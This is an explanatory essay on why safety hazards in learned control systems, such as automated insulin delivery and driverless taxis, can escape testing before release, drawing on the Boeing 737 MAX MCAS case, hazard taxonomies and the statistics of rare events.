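# Safety hazards that appear only after deployment in AI-enabled control systems

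## Learned controllers and how they are tested before release

A learned controller is a component that learns its behaviour from data and whose outputs steer a physical process. Learned controllers help to drive cars, dose insulin and fly aircraft. Their makers test them at length before release, but some hazards appear only in everyday use. Machine learning supplies the controllers, while safety engineering, which developed around reactors, railways and airliners, supplies most of the methods for deciding whether a machine is fit to run near people. The two fields have little shared history and, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), still differ in methods, standards and culture.

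Most of the systems discussed below were trained by supervised learning or reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, developers supply examples labeled with the right answers, such as street images in which someone has marked every pedestrian, and an algorithm adjusts the program's numerical parameters until its outputs come close to those answers. In reinforcement learning, the program learns by trial and error, often in simulation, from a numerical reward that scores the results of its actions. This produces a policy, or control law, which is a rule that maps each observed state to an action. A policy is itself a controller, whereas a pedestrian detector affects the car's motion only through other software that uses its output. The detector's errors can still affect braking.

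### The closed loop

Control engineers call the process being controlled the plant, a term from industry that also covers a car or the glucose in a person's body. A sensor measures part of the plant, and an estimator turns these noisy, incomplete measurements into a best guess at the plant's current state. The controller uses that guess to compute an action, which an actuator, such as a pump or a brake, carries out. The plant then changes, partly because of the action and partly because of its surroundings, and the sensor measures the result. The loop usually includes a person, either a user who enters facts that the sensors cannot detect or a supervisor who can advise, correct or stop the machine.

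The same circle in symbols, with x(t) for the state of the plant at step t:

- measurement: y(t) = h(x(t)) + noise
- estimate: z(t), computed from the measurements so far
- action: u(t) = π(z(t), p(t)), where π is the controller and p(t) is what the person has entered
- next state: x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)), where w(t) stands for outside disturbances such as a meal or another driver

The action u(t) appears in the last line, so the loop is closed, meaning the controller's actions change what it senses next. In a program that sorts photographs, by contrast, mislabeling one picture doesn't affect which picture it receives next.

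### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes have lost the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lets glucose pass from the blood into the body's tissues. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, while too much causes low blood glucose (hypoglycemia), which can be dangerous within an hour. An automated insulin delivery system, or artificial pancreas, has a glucose sensor under the skin, an insulin pump, and an algorithm. According to the FDA, the US medical device regulator, the algorithm connects the sensor and pump and adjusts the dose with little or no input from the patient.

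Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues (2026), in *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*, describe the normal cycle. The algorithm takes the latest glucose reading and its rate of change, forecasts glucose over the next 30 to 60 minutes (most often), and then changes the pump's background rate or delivers a very small dose. It commonly repeats this every five minutes, though *Closed-loop therapy*, a review of the approved systems, gives a range of five to ten. The glucose target is between 87 and 180 mg/dL, depending on the product and its settings. The forecast matters so much because the pump can add or withhold insulin but cannot remove it.

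Most commercial insulin delivery systems use model predictive control. The algorithm uses a mathematical model of the body to compute where glucose would go under different doses, selects the best sequence, delivers only the first dose, and starts again at the next reading. One product line uses an older method, proportional-integral-derivative control, which sets the dose from the present error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing. Another uses fuzzy logic, a set of graded if-then rules. Few of these are learned controllers in the strict sense, though some adapt to their user over time. Strict examples exist in research. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes AIDANET, in which a small neural network replaces the predictive algorithm. Six adults used it for a week in a pilot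 study. Insulin delivery is still a good running example for learned controllers because it has every part of the loop in a small and well-studied form, including a person whose inputs matter.

The user announces meals to the system because glucose from food can enter the blood faster than insulin from under the skin begins to act. The user usually enters the grams of carbohydrate, and the pump gives a larger dose to cover the meal. Engineers call this a hybrid closed loop. According to *Fully closed-loop systems*, all commercial systems need some carbohydrate entry for the best results, although one of them, the iLet, accepts a rough description of the meal instead of a count. Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues (2026), in *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, treat manual announcement as a key obstacle to full automation and found 69 studies of algorithms that try to detect or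 compensate for unannounced meals.

### Driverless taxis

The second example, the driverless taxi, has far more parts. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs the best-documented service. Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that it reached 14 cities. These cars operate at what the industry calls Level 4, which means they drive without a human driver within limits the maker has set in advance.

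Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the three main types of sensor on each car. Lidar measures the three-dimensional shape of the scene with laser light, cameras pick up signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speeds and still works in heavy rain or fog. The car also uses a detailed map. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the driving software, which performs perception, prediction and planning in turn. One learned component fuses the sensor data over time into objects and their properties. A second, slower component, a model trained on images and language, helps with scenes that need interpretation, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. A third component uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate a path for the car. A separate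 validation layer checks that path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. This layer is a runtime monitor, a component that watches the system in operation and raises an alarm or intervenes.

People help through remote assistance, in which a person at a distance advises the vehicle. In a typical case from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the car approaches roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern, and the software sends a human agent a question about which lane they close. The agent looks at live camera feeds and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, then answers or, in harder cases, proposes a path. Waymo said in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that an answer takes seconds on average. The car's software continues to drive during that time, usually resolves the question before the answer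 arrives, and can discard the advice.

The agents work as a pool, taking the next request rather than watching particular cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any moment in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43 cars. Other companies work in much the same way. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which covers seven of them, describes agents giving guidance, approvals and clarifications, but generally not steering or braking remotely. Tesla is an exception because it lets staff drive a car remotely as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour.

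### Some terms

A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm under some conditions in the system's surroundings. A car one car length behind a truck at freeway speed is in a hazardous state even if the truck never brakes.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions (places, weather, speeds, users) for which a system is designed and approved. The National Academies give the example of a system meant only for freeways in daytime and good weather.

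*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines post-deployment as the period after a system enters at least partial working operation. Under this definition, a small pilot service with real passengers is already deployed.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers built a system on and the data it meets in use.

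### The evidence before release

Safety engineers begin by defining the operational design domain, dividing it into scenarios, and identifying what could go wrong in each. In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, Dietterich (2025) uses the example of a heavy truck on a freeway when another vehicle cuts in from the left. The hazard analysis lists a front, rear or side collision and a departure from the road. The risk assessment then sets a tolerable level of risk, in this example one death per 100 million hours, or more than 11,000 years of continuous driving. Engineers next choose safeguards, such as a minimum following distance and a rule to slow down when another vehicle overtakes. From these they derive requirements for the accuracy of perception, the response time of the controller and the reliability of the brakes. A hazard analysis can show which dangers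 the designers foresaw and which safeguard addresses each one.

Requirements are harder to turn into parts when a part is learned, because nobody can write an ordinary specification of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. The National Academies treat the training examples as the specification. For each scenario, the designers state how much data the component needs and in what ways the data must vary, and a separate team collects its own data for testing.

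The least expensive tests run the component on recordings. Engineers feed it stored sensor data and compare its outputs with the right answers, scenario by scenario. They can also check whether its stated probabilities are accurate. If a predictor gives a 99% probability that a pedestrian will move to one of a set of places, the pedestrian should end up in that set 99 times in 100. In a retrospective analysis, the AIDANET developers compared the network's small insulin doses with those of the algorithm it replaced, and 99% of them differed by less than 0.0317 units. Engineers call such tests open-loop because the recorded traffic or glucose does not react to the component's outputs. These tests can show how often, and in which recorded situations, the outputs are wrong.

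Simulation closes the loop. When the simulated car brakes, the simulated traffic behind it brakes too. Waymo (2026) reports billions of virtual miles and describes a model that generates the camera and lidar images for them, so that engineers can stage a wrong-way driver as often as they like. For insulin, the simulator needs a model of the body. A small classic one, which Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security*, use in their own work, has two equations:

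- dG/dt = −(p₁ + X)·G + p₁·G_b + R/V
- dX/dt = −p₂·X + p₃·(I − I_b)

G is blood glucose and I is insulin in the blood; G_b and I_b are their resting levels. X is the delayed effect of insulin on glucose, R is the rate at which glucose from a meal arrives, V is the volume that glucose spreads through, and the three p's are constants that differ between people. In the first equation, glucose falls faster when X is large and rises when food comes in. In the second, X follows insulin with a lag. A controller that is not told about a meal has to infer R from G after G has started to rise.

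Developers of insulin controllers commonly use a larger model, the UVA/Padova simulator, which the FDA has approved. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *In-silico evaluation of an artificial pancreas achieving automatic glycemic control*, tested a controller on 100 virtual patients with large meals and with errors added to the sensor and the pump. The controller had done well under milder conditions, but here it put the virtual patients at high risk of hypoglycemia. After the researchers added a calculation of the insulin still active in the body and a way to adapt the controller's caution, the patients spent 86% of the time in the normal range at low risk. Such simulations can show how the whole loop behaves in situations too rare or dangerous to stage with people.

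Model-based verification uses the same kind of model as simulation, but instead of following one run at a time, it computes a reach set, the collection of all states that the model can get to from a range of starting conditions. For example, if a reach set covers every possible run from starting glucose levels between 100 and 140 mg/dL and stays above 70, then the model's glucose level cannot fall below 70 from any of those starting levels, including the ones nobody thought to simulate. Exact reach sets are infeasible to compute for most realistic systems, as Ngabonziza and colleagues explain, so verification tools approximate them. Within the accuracy of the approximation, verification can show that the model never enters an unsafe state from the conditions covered.

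After simulation, engineers stage encounters with the actual vehicle on a closed course, away from the public. These tests can show that the hardware and software work together as the simulator assumed. In supervised trials, the complete system runs in its intended surroundings while a test driver, or clinical staff monitoring a patient, stands ready to take over. Medical trials also use a comparison group. In one trial that Galeano and colleagues review, researchers randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 to 71 to either a commercial closed-loop insulin system or a pump and sensor without the automation. Over six months, the closed-loop group spent 11 percentage points more time in the target glucose range and had less hypoglycemia. A supervised trial can show how a system performs under ordinary conditions, for the kinds of people and places the trial included.

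A safety case joins these pieces into a structured argument that supports each safety claim with stated evidence and reasoning. Reviewers can trace a claim such as "this car is acceptably safe in this city" down to a particular braking test, and judge whether the evidence as a whole supports release within the operational design domain. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, sets out how to build a safety case. A learned system is rarely released only once. Waymo, for example, retrains its driving software on events from the road, tests each new version in simulation, and deploys it only after finding no unreasonable risk under its safety framework.

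The hazards that testing before release misses come from three sources. Some are interaction hazards, in which components that each behave as specified, or nearly so, are unsafe in combination. Others arise when the environment changes, so that the roads, the weather or the patient's body no longer match the data and models behind the design. The rest come from the people using or supervising the system, who may enter something the designers did not assume, or enter nothing.

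## Which hazards count as unknown before deployment

Somebody already knew about many of the hazards that appear after deployment. *Detection of Unknown-Unknowns in Human-in-Loop Human-in-Plant Systems* (Maity, Banerjee and Gupta, 2023) strictly defines an unknown unknown as a hazardous situation that nobody had tested for in the system and nobody had previously seen in its domain. The system is a single product, such as one company's insulin pump, and the domain is the application it shares with competing products, such as automated insulin delivery. The paper's abstract gives a looser definition that includes every operating scenario that design and validation did not account for. Under the looser definition, a hazard that every competitor fixed years ago would still count, so the strict definition is a better guide to what a manufacturer could have known.

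### The error lattice

Maity and colleagues sort errors by whether the product deals with them and whether the field already knows about them. This gives four cells, which they arrange as a lattice with arrows for moves between cells. The first word of each cell's label refers to the product and the second to the field.

| Cell | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known / known | The product has a safeguard that prevents serious failures, and the field knows the problem | Errors in an insulin system's glucose sensor |
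| Known / unknown | The product has a safeguard, but it often fails, here and in rival products | Alerts that predict low blood glucose; object detection in partly automated cars |
| Unknown / known | The field knows the problem, but this product has no safeguard | An aircraft safety module that did not work for buyers who opted out of it |
| Unknown / unknown | Nobody tested for the problem and nobody in the field had seen it | An insulin cartridge fault, before it first occurred in the Medtronic 670G pump |

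The paper's text and diagram define the labels slightly differently. In the text, an error is known in the system if the makers tested for it, but in the diagram they must also have mitigated it. An error that a company tested for but didn't mitigate can therefore belong in different cells. The known / unknown cell is also oddly named, since people in the field know that object detectors miss things but lack a remedy that works.

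### The ISO 21448 grid

The car industry has a similar scheme in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards that arise because the specification left something out, or because a sensor or algorithm was not good enough for the conditions, even though nothing has broken. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers failed parts and ordinary software faults.

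Engineers who follow ISO 21448 place each relevant driving scenario in one of four areas, depending on whether they know of it and whether it causes hazardous behaviour. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car following a truck that carries plates of ice. The car's sensors detect the load poorly, and the car does not increase its following distance. If no engineer has thought of ice on trucks, the scenario is unknown and hazardous (area 3). It becomes known and hazardous (area 2) once somebody thinks of it or a test drive reveals it, and known and non-hazardous (area 1) once a redesign makes the car leave a safe gap. Area 4 contains the non-hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of.

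The aim is to shrink area 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. But its size is a poor measure of safety, because the areas represent numbers of scenarios, not their risk (*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, 2024). A team could eliminate a hundred rare scenarios with minor consequences and leave one that is common and lethal. ISO 21448 suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), but Burton and McDermid point out in *Closing the gaps* (2023) that it gives no guidance on setting a numerical threshold for acceptable risk. Putze and colleagues found a more basic problem. Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behaviour", although ISO 21448 uses the term in its definition of a hazard. Two careful teams could therefore put the same scenario in different areas.

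The lattice and the grid differ most in whose knowledge counts. The grid has one line between known and unknown, so a hazard new to everyone and one that a competitor documented years ago can both fall in area 3. The lattice separates these two cases, but it has no category for the harmless surprises in area 4.

The lattice and the grid also differ in scope. Maity and colleagues limit unknown unknowns to user inputs that nobody certified as safe and to hidden faults in sensors or actuators. A hidden hardware fault, including a car's equivalent of the insulin cartridge fault, would normally fall under ISO 26262 and so outside the grid. ISO 21448 covers misuse that designers could reasonably foresee but excludes deliberate abuse. ISO's 2021 draft of the standard gives the example of a driver who uses a substitute hand to fool the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. Such abuse could still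 be an unknown unknown in the lattice if nobody had tested for it or seen it before.

Neither scheme depends on how unusual an input is for the learned component, although *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) uses inputs from outside the training data as its example of the unknown and unsafe category.

### Four meanings of "unknown"

After an accident, people may use "unknown" for four quite different situations, and each calls for a different remedy.

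Under the strict definition, a hazard is unknown before deployment only if nobody imagined it. Burton and McDermid call the underlying condition ontological uncertainty, in which a model omits something relevant and the omission can't be detected from within the model. Correcting it requires information from outside the model, such as observations of the system in use.

A hazard that someone imagined before deployment but judged too rare or too mild to matter was a known hazard with a risk estimate. If it later kills people, investigators need to re-examine the estimate and its assumptions, because imagining more hazards would not have helped.

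A hazard can also go unhandled because the system's makers failed to find or act on information that already existed elsewhere, such as in a competitor's recall notice or in another department of the same company.

Finally, testing can miss an ordinary defect by chance. A warning called AOA Disagree was supposed to be standard on every Boeing 737 MAX airliner. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the software tied the warning to an optional display, so it did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing tested this software in July 2015 and did not notice the defect. A test on an aircraft without the optional display would probably have exposed it.

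### The case of MCAS

These definitions are harder to apply to another case from the same airliner. Boeing added a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. MCAS was a fixed rule, not a learned controller. When a fuselage sensor gave too high a reading for the angle of attack (the angle between the wings and the oncoming air), and the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. It used one sensor at a time. False readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights, on October 29, 2018 and March 10, 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

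The House committee's Democratic staff reconstructed who knew what before the first crash. In the table, FAA stands for the Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator that certified the aircraft.

| Date | What happened | Who knew | Who did not, as far as the committee found |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and finds the result "catastrophic"; another needs about 4 seconds | Boeing engineers, who repeat the finding in six internal documents from 2015 to 2018 | The FAA, the airlines and the two heads of the MAX programme |
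| December 2015 | An engineer asks whether MCAS is vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor | Colleagues; the engineer is also authorized to do certification work for the FAA | The chief project engineer, who did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor |
| March 2016 | Boeing lets MCAS act at lower speeds and raises its maximum stabilizer movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees | The programme's heads and, according to Boeing, FAA staff on numerous occasions | The FAA official who agrees, at Boeing's request, to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
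| June 2016 | A meeting considers false sensor readings that set off MCAS and sees no need for a redesign | The engineers and pilots involved | The chief project engineer, who did not know that MCAS could activate repeatedly |

Boeing's formal hazard assessment covered unwanted activation too. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed it in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing rated the hazard "major", less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would immediately recognize and counter the stabilizer's movement. Its simulator tests reproduced this movement but not the sensor failure that caused it. On the real flights, the false sensor reading also set off a stick shaker (a stall warning that vibrates the control column) and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. None of the crews responded as Boeing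 had assumed.

The MCAS hazard therefore belongs in the unknown / known cell rather than among the unknown unknowns, since the field knew about it and this aircraft had no adequate safeguard. The House committee cites a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of these sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment. Boeing also had a safer design on the KC-46, a military tanker, where MCAS used at least two sensors, could move the stabilizer only once per activation, and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the stick.

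That placement depends on reading the first axis as "dealt with". If it means "tested for", the answer is less clear, because Boeing tested unwanted activation but without the alarms. If the ISO grid applied to aircraft, this would have been a known hazardous scenario whose risk the engineers wrongly accepted. The best case for calling any of it unknown is that nobody had simulated the false reading, repeated activation and simultaneous alarms together. Even so, participants in the June 2016 meeting noted, according to the minutes, that the stick shaker would react to the same failure, and they concluded that MCAS was "small in comparison".

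Maity and colleagues place MCAS in the same cell for a doubtful reason. They cite the safety module in the table above, which they describe as a way to disengage MCAS. They probably mean the AOA Disagree warning, which depended on an option but only alerted pilots that the two sensors differed. Crews could stop MCAS with a pair of cutout switches, which did not depend on that option.

### Unknown to whom

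Calling a hazard "unknown" can excuse poor analysis when the word means "unknown to the people who signed off", as it often does. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that when he approved MCAS he did not know about the single sensor, the repeated activation or the 10-second result. The hazard was unknown to him, although Boeing engineers had discussed all three in writing. A company could also create unknowns by keeping people uninformed. In 2013 a Boeing team planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact".

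Boeing's own documents called the simulator result catastrophic years before anyone died, so hindsight can't explain that result away. Hindsight does make the record look worse, because the committee's staff worked from an estimated 600,000 pages after two crashes, and an engineer's question that turned out to be right stands out among many that did not. An FAA office had begun its own review before the second crash. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, the draft review found that Boeing had met every certification requirement, but implied that the assumptions about pilots' reaction times were faulty.

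Defenders of the vocabulary can reply that an error moves between cells as knowledge spreads. In the lattice, a maker can adopt a remedy the field already has, or the field can adopt a remedy one maker developed. ISO's 2021 draft likewise allows a gap in the specification to be known or unknown "at a given point in the system lifecycle". Calling something "unknown" then requires saying when and to whom. The insulin cartridge fault was an unknown unknown until it happened, and after that no pump maker could call it one.

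This reply supports the classification, but "unknown" is still a weak defence. After the first MAX crash, the regulator, the airlines and the pilots all learned about MCAS. Good Morning America reported that an FAA analysis estimated there could be more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's life of about 45 years if nobody changed the software. Boeing and the FAA agreed that the software needed changes but, according to Aviation Week, judged that the risk did not justify more than the directive already in force. The second crash came from a hazard that they had recognized and judged tolerable for the time being.

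An error also moves to a different cell only if the people who know about it tell others. Boeing identified the AOA Disagree defect in August 2017, postponed the repair until 2020, and drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. A year later, it gave Lion Air, which would have the first crash, a manual that described the warning as working.

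## Why tests before release cannot rule these hazards out

A manufacturer could act on everything that anyone knew and still release a system that passes every test but is dangerous in ways the tests could not reveal. Five premises support this conclusion, concerning rare events, unseen situations, tests on recordings, mathematical proofs and software updates. Hugues and Cancila (2022), in *Increasingly-Autonomous CPS*, go further and argue that safety evaluation "becomes impossible" because engineers can describe what an AI component should do only through examples and cannot test all conditions. They therefore want designers to concentrate on making systems resilient. Their claim about evaluation is too strong, because tests can put firm limits on common harms, and engineers can calculate how common a harm must be for tests to do this.

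### Rare events

Suppose a car has the same small chance λ of a fatal crash in every mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−λn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs so many clean miles that a car with rate λ would get through them only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives:

- n = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to American roads, where human drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A company would have to drive its driverless cars about 275 million miles without a death to show that they do no worse. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, and RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) noted that no known fleet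 was then that large.

Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing it is below a limit. An estimate accurate to within 20% requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, where 1.96 is the standard multiplier for 95% confidence. At the human rate, the same hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. A safer car would need even more miles to reach 96 deaths.

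The formula is not specific to cars. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, made the general argument about software in life-critical systems. Showing that a system fails no more than once per billion hours, a common target for airliners, requires three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

A hazard can seem to arrive with deployment even though the car hasn't changed, because the fleet drives many more miles after release than it did in trials. If a car meets a situation on average once per 10 million miles and handles it dangerously, a trial of 5 million miles has a probability of e^(−0.5), or about 61%, of never meeting it. After release, a fleet driving 2 million miles a week would meet it about every five weeks. Waymo reported more than 4 million miles a week in March 2026, a rate that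 would shorten the interval to about two and a half weeks.

In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016), Peter Bishop of the safety consultancy Adelard argued for counting crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and airbags will still stop most crashes from becoming fatal when software drives. A hundred cars driving 10,000 miles each would then be enough. Kalra and Paddock's figures support this arithmetic, since a few million miles without an injury or crash can show that injury and crash rates are no worse than those of human drivers.

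This is a good reply as long as deaths remain a fairly steady share of crashes, but that share can change. In Waymo's figures through June 2026, crashes with a serious injury or a death make up under 2% of its injury crashes, compared with nearly 6% in the human benchmark. Some of the difference may come from Waymo's fuller reporting of minor injuries, and the change is in the safer direction. But a controller that rarely had minor crashes and very occasionally failed at high speed would raise the share of deaths, and would still look safe if judged by its number of crashes.

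### Situations nobody has met

The formula for rare events applies to an outcome that engineers have chosen to count. Estimating coverage is a separate problem, because it requires knowing what share of the situations the system will encounter are of a kind its developers have never recorded.

I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a way to estimate this from the record itself. Take a log of n encounters sorted into types, remove one encounter, and check whether its type still appears in the rest of the log. It fails to appear only if that type occurred exactly once. Repeating this for every encounter shows how often an encounter in the log would have been new, given the others. If f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once, the estimate is:

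- chance that the next encounter is of an unseen type ≈ f₁/n

Suppose a trial logs 10,000 encounters and 40 types appear once each. The chance that the next encounter is of an unseen type is about 0.4%. A fleet with 50,000 encounters a day would at first have about 200 a day of types not seen in the trial. The more obvious method, treating each type's share of the log as its probability, gives unseen types no probability at all, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) points out.

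*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the Good–Turing estimate has an expected squared error of at most about 0.62/n for n encounters. With 10,000 encounters, the typical error is up to 0.8 percentage points in the worst case, so an estimate of 0.4% may be unreliable. The method also assumes that encounters are independent and drawn from the conditions of later use. A trial that repeats the same few routes violates both assumptions.

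In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) applied the coupon collector's problem to driving. The problem asks how many random draws a collector needs to get every coupon in a set. With 100 equally common scenario types, seeing them all takes about 519 encounters on average, because the last few missing types take a long time to turn up. Real scenario types are far from equally common, and one that occurs once in a million encounters takes about a million encounters on average to appear. Hauer and colleagues also stress that it is always possible to find another type on real roads, so the total number of types is unknown.

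Both calculations depend on what counts as a type. "A car cuts in" could be one type, or hundreds if engineers distinguish speed, gap, lighting and road surface. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show how much this matters in *Blind-Spot Mass*, using data from wristbands that recognise physical activity and from hospital admissions, not from driving. They measure the total probability of all states with fewer than a chosen number of examples. In public data from two people wearing motion sensors, sorting by activity alone gave 14 states. Adding the tilt of the sensor raised this to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. With still finer sorting, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples.

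They found the same 95% in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and they take this as a sign that the method is general. A simpler explanation is that 275 cases spread over many codes will leave most codes with fewer than five. Their calculations also used observed shares as probabilities, which gives zero weight to any state that nobody has seen. The more useful result is that the outcome depends on how the cases are sorted, because coarse categories can make any dataset look complete.

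A proposed framework for approving automated cars nevertheless requires test scenarios that adequately cover the operational design domain. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) presents coverage measures for scenarios collected from driving data.

Learned controllers can work in situations they were not trained on because they generalise, and most new situations are harmless variations on old ones. But according to the National Academies, safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get a response between their two responses. Some learning algorithms do not reliably behave this way. Roads and hospitals are also what the National Academies call open worlds, where new kinds of vehicle or disease appear even within the approved conditions, and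 a new kind of vehicle need not lie between two old ones.

An average score can also hide the problem. Suppose 2% of encounters are of poorly covered types, and a detector is right 60% of the time on these and 99.5% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is still 98.7%.

### Tests on recordings

Open-loop test results transfer poorly to closed-loop operation. In a recorded drive, the next image shows where the original car went, regardless of what the component under test would have done.

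In the test of AIDANET, 99% of the neural network's insulin doses came within 0.0317 units of the older algorithm's. With a dose every five minutes, or 288 a day, random differences of this size would mostly cancel, but differences in the same direction could add up to about nine units a day. About three doses a day would differ by more than 0.0317 units. The recorded glucose had followed the older algorithm's doses, so it cannot show how the network's different doses would have affected glucose. In a live loop, small errors can also compound, as each one moves the system further from the states the network was trained on.

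*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2020) examined networks that steer a car from camera images. Offline tests measured the networks' steering errors on fixed sets of images, and online tests let them drive in a simulator. Many of the safety violations in the simulator had not shown up as large errors offline, but large offline errors always went with severe violations online. Offline testing is therefore useful for rejecting a bad component but weak as grounds for accepting one.

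Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt examined the proposal, popular in industry and among certifiers, to reuse recorded drives as a standard test for every automated car. They concluded that this is generally equivalent to random testing. A recorded near miss was difficult for the car that recorded it, but would be easy for a more cautious system that had slowed down earlier. That system might instead have trouble with a part of the recording that was uneventful for the original car.

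*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to vehicles and drones that use large language and vision models. As information passes from sensors through perception and planning to physical action, some of it can be lost at each step, including how uncertain the perception was. A strong benchmark score for one model is therefore not enough to establish how the assembled system will behave.

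Feedback can also make a system safer than its components. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame may find the same pedestrian in the next, before the car needs to brake, so an offline test can overstate danger as well as understate it. Before release, developers follow tests on recordings with tests in simulation, where everything outside the controller is a model.

### Proofs and their assumptions

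Engineers can rarely verify the learned parts of a system mathematically, because they have no ordinary specification to prove them against, so they usually have to rely on testing. Mathematical verification, where it is possible, seems to avoid the difficulties with sampling, since a reach set covers infinitely many runs at once. According to the National Academies, existing methods can certify that certain small changes to an image will not alter a network's output, but the permitted changes are narrow and the methods do not scale to large networks.

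Smaller systems such as insulin controllers are easier to verify, but the model is the weak point. In the two-equation model of glucose and insulin described earlier, a proof that glucose stays above 70 mg/dL needs limits on the constants that differ between people, on how fast a meal delivers glucose, and on what the user enters. For example, it might assume that every announced meal arrives within 20 minutes. If a user announces dinner, receives the insulin and is then called away before eating, the proof is still valid but no longer applies to them.

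Ngabonziza and colleagues also note that tools only approximate the reach set, so the result is uncertain for some uses. Designers usually try to make those uses unlikely, but a user can still operate the system in one of those ways.

Some verification tools compute a set that is certain to contain every state the model can reach, so they may raise false alarms but will not miss an unsafe state within the model. They can also use a wider model that covers a range of patients and meals. But if a proof must allow for announced meals that never arrive, a controller that gives a full insulin dose at the announcement will fail it, and one that passes will dose so cautiously that glucose runs high after every real meal. To get a useful controller, the designer has to exclude some behaviour from the proof, even though people can still behave that way.

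### Software updates

Test results may not hold for later versions of a system. Conventional software has this problem too, but it is worse for a learned component, because retraining to correct one mistake changes parameters that the component also uses in other situations. Hardware changes can invalidate even more of the test results. An engineer interviewed for *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023) said that after a change of sensor setup, "we might end up re-collecting data and scenarios again".

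Suppose a release runs for six weeks on a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, for a total of 24 million miles. If nobody dies, the company can conclude from the formula for rare events, with 95% confidence, only that the release causes fewer than about 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles. That upper limit is more than eleven times the human rate in the RAND study. If each release has to be judged on its own record, these miles don't count toward the next one.

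Waymo's published record pools all its driverless miles across software and hardware versions, on the grounds that dividing them would weaken the statistics. Researchers studying automatic braking, an older technology, likewise group several manufacturers' systems to measure the overall effect. Pooling is reasonable when successive versions behave alike, and most updates probably leave most behaviour unchanged. A company can also run each new version through every scenario in its library before release. This protects against known failures returning, but for a failure that no scenario in the library contains, the company can only assume that the new version resembles the old. Researchers cannot use the pooled record to test that assumption for the newest version, which has contributed the fewest miles.

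### Simulation, searches for failures and the driverless record

Testers can use simulation to create events that are rare in real driving. In a search-based test of a cut-in, an algorithm varies the speeds, the gap and the timing, scores each run by how close the cars come, and keeps adjusting them to find the worst result. Pretschner and colleagues recommend running this kind of search within each scenario type, and repeating it for each new system, instead of using recorded drives.

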